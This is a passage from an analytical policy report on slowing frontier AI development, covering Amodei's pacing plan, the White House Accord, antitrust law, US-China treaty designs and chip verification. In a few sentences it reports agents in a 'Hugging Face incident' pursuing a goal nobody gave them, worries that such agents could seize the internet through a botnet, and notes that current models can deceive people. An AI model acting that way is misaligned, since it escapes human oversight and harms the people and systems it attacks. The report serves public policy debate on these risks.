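Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction, accused the signatories of "softpedaling". Soares argued that officials would immediately close a bridge if some experts put the chance of disastrous failure at 2–20% and others put it at 90%. He also doubted that security measures and oversight could restrain AI that was rapidly improving itself. Mowshowitz shares much of this worry but defends the mild wording because people who disagreed about the size of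 the danger or when to act could all sign. However, the wording also lets a signatory support building the tools for a slowdown and later oppose every proposal to use them.

### Amodei's plan and the replies

In September, Amodei went beyond preparation and argued that developers should slow down now. His first reason was that AI's growing ability to build its successors had drastically accelerated progress since roughly the summer. His second was that the Hugging Face incident had shown how a group of agents could pursue a goal nobody gave them. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

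Amodei had thought earlier calls for a pause made little sense because researchers could not have used the extra time well. The models of 2023 were too weak to deceive people or carry out attacks in any significant way, so researchers could learn little from them about controlling dangerous AI. Current models can do these things, and he thinks even one or two extra years of studying them could greatly reduce the risk. This is plausible, but the benefit of pacing then depends on what companies do with the time. A company that slowed its releases without moving researchers to safety would reduce the risk much less.

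The plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each frontier developer admits embedded evaluators.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked AI progress.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

In terms of the game, the evaluators raise the chance of detection and the agreement defines what counts as racing. The plan is less clear about the penalty for racing. Companies can't fine one another, and they may be willing to accept public embarrassment in exchange for a lead. A government could impose a fine, or each company could leave a large deposit with a third party and lose it if it cheated. Amodei acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination would be legally difficult without government support.

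*Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026), a commentary otherwise hostile to Amodei, reports that Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all agreed within hours. Their agreement was mostly general. Altman gave the most detail, according to ABC News. He expected progress to remain rapid but thought it "should be slower than it otherwise could be", because safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use) and monitoring take time and money. He welcomed federal safety standards and said OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before acting.

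Altman described a modest kind of pacing, a slowdown that results from doing safety work properly, while Amodei also wanted explicit limits on progress. A company could accept Altman's version and still release models as fast as its safety staff allowed.

### Five principles for legislation

Amodei's November sequel moved from agreement among companies towards law. Each of its five principles for American legislation has some counterpart in what companies already do voluntarily, but the later principles have weaker ones.

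| Principle | Voluntary practice by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Anthropic publishes risk reports, and several companies have let METR assess the risks from their internal models |
| Testing and auditing | Major American developers have agreed to government tests before release, and six companies have promised to hire outside auditors |
| Embedded evaluators | METR has a team inside Anthropic, and OpenAI has agreed to narrower arrangements |
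| Speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement | Developers have no common limit, though Anthropic has its own threshold for accelerated research |
| Pacing the frontier | Developers have no common commitment, though OpenAI has paused some of its own work |

Risk assessment also has some legal backing, since California already requires large developers to report summaries of their assessments. The practices near the top of the table give outsiders information and require relatively little sacrifice from a company. The last two would require a company to give up progress that a competitor might keep, and the two-company game predicts that companies won't do this alone. OpenAI's November proposal for capability limits is meant to fill this gap, but it has no numbers yet.

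A speed limit on recursive self-improvement would target AI's contribution to building its own successors. Pacing the frontier is broader and could also apply to progress from more chips or better human ideas. Both would be hard to write into law. For example, METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration was too uncertain to show whether the pace had doubled, so a court could not have used it to enforce a limit of twice the normal rate.

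Legislators could instead limit things that inspectors can count. They might cap the share of a company's compute that AI systems use for research without human direction, or require a person to approve each major change that an AI system proposes to the training of its successor. Such rules would be easier to enforce but also easier to get around. For example, a company could have an engineer approve hundreds of changes a day without really supervising them.

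Amodei says Anthropic has taken first steps towards following the framework voluntarily and hopes to formalise them. He considers stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable, but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely.

### The White House Accord

The companies' most formal joint commitment so far is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the Trump administration's name for AI) of 29 September. The chief executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed it, as did OpenAI's president. The text is about a page long and says that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely" (quoted in Deutscher, 2026, *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*).

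Companies that train and deploy frontier models should, according to the Accord, have four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, summarises:

1. Internal controls monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and should prevent models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways.
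2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of auditors, and makes sure that problems get fixed.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. The Accord says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into laws or regulations.

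On 3 December, the White House announced the first dates. The six companies agreed to form their internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). This order is awkward because the companies will choose their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, so auditors may at first mostly measure each company against its own rules.

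None of these commitments is legally binding. Mascellino reports that the Accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and President Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. A company that missed the December deadline would face embarrassment and perhaps the president's anger. But if a company falsely told the public it had hired an independent auditor, the Federal Trade Commission could act against it under American consumer law, which forbids deceptive business practices. The incident-reporting laws in California and Europe bind companies whether or not they signed the Accord.

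In June the US government also used its existing powers against a developer, applying export controls that in effect took Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 off the market. It let them return after working with the company to strengthen their security (Fortune, August 2026). Companies therefore have some reason to keep even voluntary promises to the government. But they can't know in advance what would prompt such action, so this power is a poor substitute for a published rule with a stated penalty.

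Amodei called the Accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said that the companies were accepting responsibility for AI safety (Basu, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026). Mark Zuckerberg of Meta also described it as a start (The Hitavada, *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’*, 2026). Several of the practices already existed at the six companies, according to Deutscher, and internal controls had not prevented the summer's break-ins. The outside auditors and board committees could still help, because people other than the developers' own managers would have a duty to look for gaps.

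The Accord does little about racing, however, because a company could run all four layers perfectly and still advance as fast as it liked. The regular meetings are probably its most useful feature for pacing, because they give rivals an official place to negotiate, as long as their lawyers let them discuss pacing.

### The antitrust obstacle

The main American antitrust law, the Sherman Act of 1890, prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Agreements to limit output are among the most serious violations. Executives can go to prison for them, and injured customers can sue for three times their losses. If Anthropic, Google and OpenAI agreed to delay better models, a prosecutor or customer could argue that they were limiting output.

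Good intentions may not protect companies from antitrust law if they agree to hold back. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected the defence because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. An AI agreement might fare better if it dealt narrowly with a demonstrated danger, but few company lawyers would want to rely on that.

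Companies can legally do a lot without any exemption. Each can slow down on its own, and competitors can jointly ask the government to regulate them, as "Pacing the Frontier" does. They can usually also develop technical safety standards together. The legal risk grows as the talks move from how to test a model to when to release it.

The quickest way for governments to reduce the remaining antitrust risk is a business review letter, in which the Justice Department says whether it intends to challenge a proposed agreement. Customers and state attorneys general could still sue. The Defense Production Act of 1950 offers stronger protection. It lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements among companies for national defence and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this power in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies during the COVID-19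 pandemic. But the attorney general must first find that a less anticompetitive agreement could not achieve the same purpose, and whether slowing AI counts as national defence is debatable.

Congress could also pass an exemption written for AI. Or it could set the limits itself or have a regulator set them, so that companies would be obeying the law and wouldn't need an agreement with each other. Limits set this way would raise the fewest legal problems and carry the penalty that voluntary plans lack, but they would probably take the longest to put in place.

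An American antitrust exemption would not protect companies from competition law abroad. The European Union's competition rules specifically prohibit agreements that limit or control technical development, although they allow exceptions for agreements that benefit consumers. Companies that sell models in Europe would also need assurances from EU regulators.

Some critics think AI companies should not be exempted from antitrust law. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an exemption a ruse. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objects that a handful of powerful companies in one country would decide how fast everyone's technology should advance. In a response to Amodei's essay, quoted by ABC News, he argued that a few companies with shared commercial interests should not write the rules for such a consequential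 technology while a waiver shields them from antitrust law. Trent similarly thinks pacing protects the leading companies from competition.

Cohere competes with the companies Gomez criticises, but his objection is still strong. Leading developers would save billions of dollars by racing less, and could use meetings about safety to agree on prices or keep newcomers out. Altman's remark that OpenAI need not wait for an exemption also weakens the case for a broad one. The best answer is to have a public body set the limits instead of the companies. The companies could supply evidence, and the public body could hear from smaller developers and publish its reasons. An exemption could expire after two years, cover only specified steps in frontier development, and forbid any discussion of prices, customers or wages. Companies could still sell their existing models as cheaply and widely as they liked.

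### Could companies simply stop?

ABC News points out that the leading developers could in theory slow down at any time, and OpenAI's pauses show that this is possible in practice. According to Basu, Altman also delayed the company's sale of shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions". In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the political scientist Dave Karpf (2026) notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's own share sale. Karpf believes Amodei's concern is genuine but secondary to commercial ambition.

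Amodei argues that a careful company can do more good by staying near the front. He describes a "race to the top" in which rivals copy good practices to attract the same employees and customers. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice drew them to Anthropic, and says that after a few such messages those companies become much more interested in that practice. This may well work for embedded evaluators, which OpenAI promised to adopt within days. It seems less likely to work for slowing down, since a rival that doesn't slow down gains ground. Amodei also admits that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

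A leading company can still slow down somewhat without immediately losing its lead. If it is four months ahead and halves its speed, a rival moving at full speed takes eight months to catch up. During that time the frontier advances more slowly, and the company can try to persuade others to slow down too. It could announce in advance that it will return to full speed unless they do, which would limit how much it gives up and make the slowdown easier to defend to shareholders.

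Karpf's larger complaint about self-regulation is that outside monitoring fails without government enforcement and the threat of heavy fines. He compares evaluators who depend on an AI company's goodwill to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop Enron's fraud. He also cites Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who thinks the commission could already do more to hold AI companies liable for harm. The deterrence condition supports his argument, since better monitoring does little without a penalty. Amodei's November principles would put evaluators and speed limits into law, which answers part of the complaint, but Karpf would presumably still object to letting Anthropic propose the law.

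Sandra Wachter, who studies technology regulation at the Oxford Internet Institute, told the Associated Press that a slowdown is possible in theory, but that the cooperation it would require between companies and governments in many countries is "highly unrealistic" in the current state of the world. She suggests that governments make AI companies bear more responsibility for the risks they create, and limit data centres' access to electricity and water.

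Her suggestions could make cooperation easier, because liability changes the payoffs. If a racing company expects to pay an extra 1.5 in damages on average, racing alone is worth 2.5, less than the 3 from pacing together, even without an agreement. Liability works poorly for the worst dangers, since a company can't pay damages greater than its total worth and a court can't collect them after civilisation has collapsed. Compulsory insurance or a large deposit paid in advance would help when damages exceed a company's worth. Limits on electricity would slow every developer in a country at once, but they would restrict hospitals' AI tools as well as dangerous research unless officials could tell the two apart.

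### The fear of losing to China

The American government's most persistent reason for resisting limits on AI is the fear of losing its lead over China. Trump cancelled a planned signing of an AI order in May because he disliked the text, and told reporters that he didn't "want to do anything that's going to get in the way of that lead", as Fortune (2026) reported in June. He later signed a version that relied on companies' voluntary cooperation. Companies can use the same fear to argue against any domestic rule.

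Altman replied in September that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". Amodei claims that coordinated pacing could preserve the American lead, and his plan combines it with continued controls on exports to China. The lead could last for a while under such a slowdown. If American companies were six months ahead and all slowed by a third, Chinese developers advancing at their old speed would need 18 months to catch up. If the Americans halved their speed, Chinese developers would need a year. The lead would last longer if Chinese developers relied on copying American advances, because they would slow down as well. But stolen weights or algorithms could end it at once.

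Fear of China is a reason to limit how long American companies hold back alone, but it doesn't rule out a slowdown lasting some months. Those months would be worth more if the companies used them to improve security, because weak security is the quickest way to lose the lead. Once the lead is gone, American companies face the same choice as any company whose rival is racing, and they will keep holding back only if Chinese developers do too.

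## Designing agreements between the United States, China and other states

If the United States slows AI development alone, the slowdown can last only until another country catches up. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China paused too but nobody else did, the next closest developer would probably need a couple of years. An agreement meant to provide more time than that needs to include both countries from the start and, before long, nearly everyone else who could build frontier AI.

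### The choices negotiators face

The first negotiations can involve only a few states, because most frontier developers are American or Chinese. A few other states matter because of the chip supply chain. Only the Dutch firm ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Taiwan's TSMC has about 90% of the market for manufacturing those chips. Including Taiwan is difficult because China claims it, so Scher and colleagues suggest copying the arrangement for its nuclear facilities. Taiwan is outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty but considers itself bound by the treaty's principles, and the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects its facilities under an agreement that includes the United States.

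Negotiators then have to choose what to limit. A foreign government can check compute more easily than capabilities, and research is the hardest to check. They might agree on a ban, a ceiling that rises over time, or only a duty to inform the other side. A stricter limit removes more danger but increases what a state could gain by cheating, so by the deterrence condition it needs better inspection or heavier penalties.

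Someone also has to run the agreement. An international body with its own staff could act quickly, but great powers rarely accept orders from one. National regulators who inspect each other are easier to accept, though each may be lenient with its own country's companies. States outside the race need a reason to join. The agreement could offer chips, access to models or a share of the profits only to members.

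### Four levels of agreement

Amodei distinguishes four levels of international agreement, from easy to hard: bans on narrow dangerous uses, shared tests before release, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and full pacing or a pause.

The United States and China already have one agreement at the first level, made in 2024, that humans would keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Scher and colleagues suggest also promising not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and other critical infrastructure. Neither government would give up much, but such promises leave both free to build more dangerous models. A victim may also be unable to tell whether an attacker used AI.

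Shared tests are riskier because the results could show a rival how far ahead a developer is, and because a good test of a model's ability to help make a pathogen itself contains dangerous knowledge. Tests before release also miss models that a company uses only internally.

Anthropic is trying a small version of the third level. It will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using that model in research on improving future models. Parekh (2026), in a newsletter on Amodei's November essay, notes that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. The mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14-day offer grossly inadequate. He supposes there might be six more generations of models between the start of full self-improvement and extremely capable AI. Six waits would total 12 weeks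 at 14 days each, or about 12 to 18 months at 60 to 90 days each. The real delay would be shorter, because developers could keep using older models for the research during each wait.

An international agreement on which models AI researchers may use would be hard to check, since American inspectors would need to know which model a Chinese laboratory's researchers had used on a given day. A limit on compute would be easier to check. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, suggests requiring companies to spend 80% of their compute on serving customers and at most 20% on research and development, according to Rodriguez and Cox's (2026) summary of their interview with him.

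### Two designs for a slowdown

Two groups have worked out the fourth level in detail. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wrote a full treaty text with fifteen articles. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026, is a year-by-year story of how the United States and China could delay superintelligence until 2040. The project presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction.

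| Matter, with articles of the draft treaty | Scher and colleagues | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| Aim (I–II) | No superintelligence until it is safe, possibly for decades | A pause at the level of top human experts in the mid-2030s, and superintelligence in 2040 |
| Control (III) | A US–China council above a technical body | National regulators, open to one another's inspection |
| Training (IV) | Fixed limits on compute | A ceiling on capabilities that both countries raise together |
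| Chips (V–VII) | All but very small clusters in monitored sites within 120 days | Nearly all chips in audited data centres, with joint control of new ones |
| Research (VIII–IX) | A ban on work that makes general AI stronger or cheaper to train | Publication of frontier research |
| Inspections, disputes and enforcement (X–XII) | Set procedures and deadlines, with force as a last resort | Case-by-case negotiation |
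| Reviews and changes (XIII–XIV) | Tests of new models, and amendments by consensus of the council | A longer pause if the safety problems remain unsolved |
| Leaving (XV) | 12 months' notice and the surrender of large chip clusters | Destruction of the data centres built under the deal |

The draft treaty bans training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and developers may use only techniques on an approved list. Smaller runs need no permission. The treaty also bans further training of existing models that uses more than 10²³ operations.

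The chip rule supports these limits by forbidding anyone to keep a cluster equivalent to more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so a hobbyist is unlikely to break the rules by accident. A cluster of that size would take a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴, so a cheat with one small cluster would make slow progress.

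The upper limit is a third of the compute that the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model, and a tenth of the level at which European regulators presume a systemic risk. Scher and colleagues set it this low because nobody can reliably predict how much training makes a model dangerous, and because algorithms keep improving. They cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today could be matched with 10²² in a little over four years, and developers could do that without permission.

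This is why the draft also restricts research. It would ban research into better ways to train general-purpose AI, methods for spreading training across many small sites, and better AI chips. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, could continue. By the authors' rough estimate, about 5,000 researchers work at the top AI companies, few enough that governments could interview a good share of them.

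The draft lets people keep running existing models because, in August 2025, these did not obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence. METR has since found that AI was the main cause of Anthropic's faster research, which makes this assumption unsafe. An agreement signed now would have to restrict what existing models work on, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this would require more invasive controls. Interviews with human researchers would also miss much of the research that AI systems do.

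Plan A takes the opposite approach to research. Kokotajlo wants companies to publish how they train their models and what happens in their research clusters, while keeping customers' conversations private. Outsiders could then spot unsafe practices and see what values a company was putting into its AI. Transparency would also let other companies and countries catch up, which Kokotajlo considers an advantage because it would prevent a few people from controlling the most powerful systems. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* also supports the idea, arguing that people could learn which practices are frightening and stop them.

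Publishing research is risky because cheats can read it too. *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), written by a contributor to the plan, estimates that inspectors would find about 98.5% of existing chips. It also estimates that a secret project using the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to set off an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself. The second estimate depends on algorithms improving slowly. If they kept improving threefold a year, then after about four years the hidden chips could train the same AI that all of the country's chips could have trained at the start.

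Plan A includes measures to slow algorithmic progress. In the comments on the AI Futures Project's announcement, one reader argued that restricting publication would slow it far more, since breakthroughs such as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, spread through open papers. Kokotajlo replied that limits on speech would make it harder for the public to judge AI's risks. Another participant pointed out that if only the American and Chinese governments knew of a very efficient algorithm, each could run it in secret. Both objections are sound. Publishing methods for checking and controlling models, but not methods for making them stronger, would avoid some of these problems, though the two kinds of methods overlap.

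The draft treaty's council at first has only two members, the United States and China, and every decision needs the consent of both, so neither could loosen the limits alone. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could tighten them for up to 30 days without waiting for the council. But the consent rule also applies to challenge inspections, which are visits to suspected secret sites, so each country could block an inspection on its own territory. The draft models these inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has a better rule, under which an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the members of its own council vote against it.

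Plan A has no such council. The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan lacks a procedure for deciding which uses of compute to allow. In reply, one of the plan's authors conceded that it is fairly structureless, but argued that open research and a threat to destroy compute would still be much better than the present situation. That may be true at the start, but over a decade officials would have to settle hundreds of disputes about new techniques, and the agreement could fail over any of them.

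Both designs offer other countries benefits for complying. Under the draft treaty, members can buy chips and run AI under supervision, while non-members cannot buy chips. In Plan A, countries that follow the rules get data centres on their territory, access to the models and a share of the wealth. That wealth would be enormous if Plan A is right that the economy would double about once a year even during the slowdown.

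The hardest part of either design is handling a member's exit. The draft treaty would require a departing state to hand over its large chip clusters or permanently disable them. Scher and colleagues admit that this goes beyond any precedent they could readily find. A state angry enough to leave would probably refuse to comply.

Under Plan A, compute would build up during the agreement. Kokotajlo says that if the agreement collapsed, the new race could start with ten or even a hundred times as much compute as the old one. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* argues that this could make the world less safe than if there had never been a deal. The build-up could cause an intelligence explosion that a shortage of compute would otherwise have prevented. To address this, the plan includes mutually assured compute destruction, which lets each side disable the other's new data centres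 if the other side breaks the deal.

Kokotajlo and colleagues estimate a 5–20% chance that governments adopt Plan A or something like it. Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15% even if they do, so on these estimates the chance that the world adopts the plan and avoids catastrophe is about 4–17%. He has already revised his estimate of adoption, according to Lawfare's *Latest in Podcasts and Multimedia*. He still prefers the plan because he considers every alternative worse.

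Its timetable is also tight. According to the interview, the president would face the decision in 2028 or 2029, and the inspection technology would take one or two years to build. But the AI Futures Project's own November forecast is that AI will probably be able to replace the best human AI researchers in 2027. Governments would therefore have to start building the technology before deciding whether to make a deal.

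### Does the danger outweigh the rivalry?

The philosophers Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at nearly all mental work, is against every country's own interest. They think a race would make catastrophe more likely by destabilising nuclear deterrence and leaving too little time for safety research. They also doubt that the winner could dominate the losers completely. They think cooperation, perhaps backed by carefully designed deterrence, could bring most of the benefits at a much lower risk.

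Critics of agreements reply that governments care about relative power, and Plan A would require the United States to give up its lead. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman argues that inspections give neither state a reason to keep accepting the deal as technology, leaders and the balance of power change. He adds that the two sides would still have to trust the monitoring equipment, the inspectors and each other's declarations.

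A simple calculation shows what the two sides disagree about. Suppose a government values winning the race at 100, sharing the lead at 60, losing at 20 and a catastrophe at 0. With Kokotajlo's 15% risk of catastrophe, an agreement is worth 0.85 × 60, or 51. If the government has a chance *w* of winning, and racing has a chance *r* of ending in catastrophe, racing is worth:

(1 − *r*) × (100*w* + 20(1 − *w*))

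| Government's chance of winning | It prefers an agreement if the risk from racing is |
|---|---|
| 20% | At any level |
| 50% | Above 15% |
| 80% | Above 39% |
| 95% | Above 47% |

The country that is behind wants an agreement in any case, while the leader wants one only if it is quite frightened of the risk from racing. Astral Codex Ten makes the same argument about China, for which an enforced tie would be better than losing. The Plan A author who replied to the critical essay concedes that China's motive weakens if it catches up or does not realise that a gap of a few months could be fatal. The American motive would then grow. In this example, an even race is the easiest to end, because both countries prefer an agreement once they put the risk from racing above 15%.

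Friedman's objection applies to the example too. Two equal rivals might sign an agreement when both put the risk at 25%. If one of them later thought it had an 80% chance of winning, it would want to leave.

But the result depends heavily on the values assumed. If winning is worth only 70, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's doubts about domination suggest, the leader with an 80% chance of winning would agree at any risk above 15%. If a government counts a catastrophe as −1,000, because extinction is far worse than defeat, it would agree at any risk above about 17%. Even an agreement that reduced the risk by only a few percentage points would then be worthwhile. Relative power blocks a deal mainly when leaders think that a catastrophe is unlikely, or see it as little worse than defeat.

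Neither government publicly treats the danger as high. At the September summit in Washington, Trump said he would leave AI regulation "exactly where it is" and cited the Justice Department as the main guardrail, according to *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026). Xi called for AI to remain "under human control". Both leaders rejected calls from the American technology industry to slow down, Al Jazeera reported in *Trump hails ‘very productive’ talks with China’s Xi* (2026).

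Xi's refusal counts against the argument that China wants a tie because it is behind. Beijing may think that it can catch up, that a lead of some months won't matter much, or that American proposals are a trick. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) hints at that last suspicion, though it is not an official position. It notes that Anthropic called for a slowdown in June only days after reportedly filing to sell shares to the public at a valuation of nearly $1 trillion. Chinese officials would probably find a proposal more believable if American companies were already under legal limits. Kokotajlo now favours having the United States regulate first and then invite China to match it. He argues that China would slow down anyway, because much of its progress builds on American work.

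### What nuclear and chemical treaties teach

Hostile states have often agreed on numerical limits, including limits below what they already had. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 made the main naval powers scrap dozens of large warships. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. Under the START treaty of 1991, each gave up more than 4,000 warheads. Arms treaties therefore offer precedents for a compute limit below the current frontier, though such a limit would be unusual for a commercial technology.

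The NPT, in force since 1970, shows that a treaty can attract members by offering them something. States that give up nuclear weapons get access to peaceful nuclear technology under inspection, and the treaty has 191 parties. But India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons without joining, and North Korea left and tested one in 2006. Scher and colleagues consider even one such failure unacceptable in an agreement on superintelligence. A violator whose system was less powerful than the best permitted models would be a smaller problem, however, so an AI agreement can tolerate some violations if inspectors find them early.

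Treaties also end when a member no longer likes the terms. Japan accepted a smaller navy than Britain and the United States in 1922, came to resent the limit, and gave notice in 1934 that it would leave. Astral Codex Ten uses more recent cases to argue that an AI deal should achieve its purpose within a decade or two. Russia suspended the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces in 2023, and it expired in 2026. The United States left the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran after barely two years.

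The Chemical Weapons Convention is in some ways a closer model for AI, because its inspectors visit ordinary commercial plants. Members have declared 97 former weapons factories and verifiably destroyed most of them. But the great powers gave up little by joining, because chemical weapons were of limited use to armies that had better weapons. Companies and armies expect AI to be far more useful. The convention also failed to stop Syria, which joined in 2013, from using chemical weapons. International investigators concluded that its air force used chlorine in a 2018 attack on the town of Douma.

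AI differs from nuclear weapons in ways that give states more reason for restraint but also make limits harder to enforce. Kokotajlo stresses that a country's own AI is far more likely to turn on it than its own missiles are, and that a president can't easily use missiles to become a dictator at home but might use superintelligence. The IAEA has long treated eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb, and that amount doesn't shrink, whereas the computing power needed for a given AI capability falls threefold each year. Model weights can also be copied, unlike plutonium.

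Kokotajlo's preferred model is the wartime alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union, in which staffs coordinated constantly while Soviet spies were stealing atomic secrets. It is a useful example of how officials might run an agreement once they had one. It is less useful for working out how to reach one, because Germany had already invaded the Soviet Union and Soviet leaders didn't need to be persuaded that there was a common enemy.

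### Where diplomacy stands in December 2026

American and Chinese leaders are talking, but they have not agreed to limit the development of AI. Trump and Xi discussed guardrails in Beijing in May but signed nothing, according to *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026). In June the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) saw little sign of an AI arms control agreement.

The September summit achieved slightly more. US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer at first reported "no specific new AI developments", Mills writes, but the next day the governments announced the channel for AI incidents. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. The summit produced no major breakthroughs, but analysts quoted in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) thought the new working groups could keep disputes from escalating. None of this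 goes beyond the first two of Amodei's levels.

The United Nations is the natural place to bring states without frontier AI developers into an agreement, but the United States and China can each veto binding decisions of its Security Council.

Britain is making the most ambitious official attempt at a wider agreement. In September, Prime Minister Andy Burnham offered Britain as a neutral mediator (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*). In 2027, Britain chairs the G20, a group of the largest economies that includes the United States and China. On 30 November, Burnham told a parliamentary committee that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it (The Straits Times, 2026, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*).

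The warning drew on a letter from the UK AI Security Institute, which Faisal (2026) quotes in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*. The institute's leaders wrote that there are "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently acts as its developers intend. Burnham also said that Britain's cybersecurity agency had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined.

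Burnham hopes that leaders will approve a "Manchester Compact" at their summit in Manchester next year. Its four principles include keeping humans in control of AI, making technology companies more open, and giving experts access to monitor AI systems, according to 金融界's *英国首相警告AI发展已至“临界点”，拟推动G20达成全球监管协议* (2026), a Chinese news report. EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026) adds that the compact would call for incident reporting and independent safety checks. These measures are close to the second level, and most governments could accept them without slowing AI development.

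Krasodomski (2026) warns in *How the UK should push for safer AI* that the plan needs the support of the United States and China. The Greek news site ENIKOS (2026), drawing on Politico's reporting, lists American reservations, Chinese ambitions and a very tight timetable among the obstacles. If the two powers refuse, Britain could still try to assemble a smaller group. Its members could require safety checks from any company that sells models in their markets, but they would have little control over models that companies use only internally. Britain would also have to negotiate separately with the places that make the chips, because Taiwan is not in the G20 and the Netherlands belongs only through the European Union.

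Britain has chosen to seek this agreement before passing a dedicated AI law, despite pressure from members of parliament, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). This spares British companies rules that other countries may not adopt. But if the talks fail, Britain will have spent a year without such a law. A government would also have a stronger case for asking others to adopt the compact's principles if it had already imposed them at home.

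## Checking compliance when states do not trust each other

In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union both said they wanted to ban all nuclear tests, but they disagreed over how many suspicious tremors foreign inspectors could investigate on site each year. The United States wanted seven inspections and the Soviet Union offered three. The treaty they signed that August left underground tests legal. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) starts from this dispute to draw warnings for AI. Two governments can want the same limit and still fail to agree on it if neither will accept the inspections the other needs.

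Verification methods let one party confirm that another is keeping an agreement. To verify a limit on AI training, inspectors must find out where the advanced chips are, what they are being used for, and whether anyone has undeclared chips. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), written by scientific advisers, calls compute one of the most promising things to check, partly because frontier developers need it.

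Nuclear inspectors can measure how far a plant has enriched its uranium, and a bomb needs much more enrichment than a power station. But computations leave no physical traces, as AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* points out, so nobody can tell from looking at a chip what it did last month. AI inspectors have to watch the chips while they run or obtain records that the operator can't fake.

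### Finding the chips

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes tracking chips, which come from very few factories, rather than relying on finding secret data centres. A state can disguise a building, and developers are learning to spread one training run over many sites, so several groups of perhaps 5,000 chips could do the work of one large data centre.

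Inspectors could start immediately by visiting declared data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure that none leave. This method is low-tech and costs little, but governments would have to let foreigners into some of their most sensitive buildings.

A chip could instead report its location remotely by answering signals from servers in known places. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres from the server. An operator can delay the reply but can't speed it up. The weak point is the secret key the chip uses to sign its replies, because anyone who extracts it can reply from somewhere else. *Tracking AI Chips*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, examines location checks for a narrower purpose, catching chips smuggled past American export controls.

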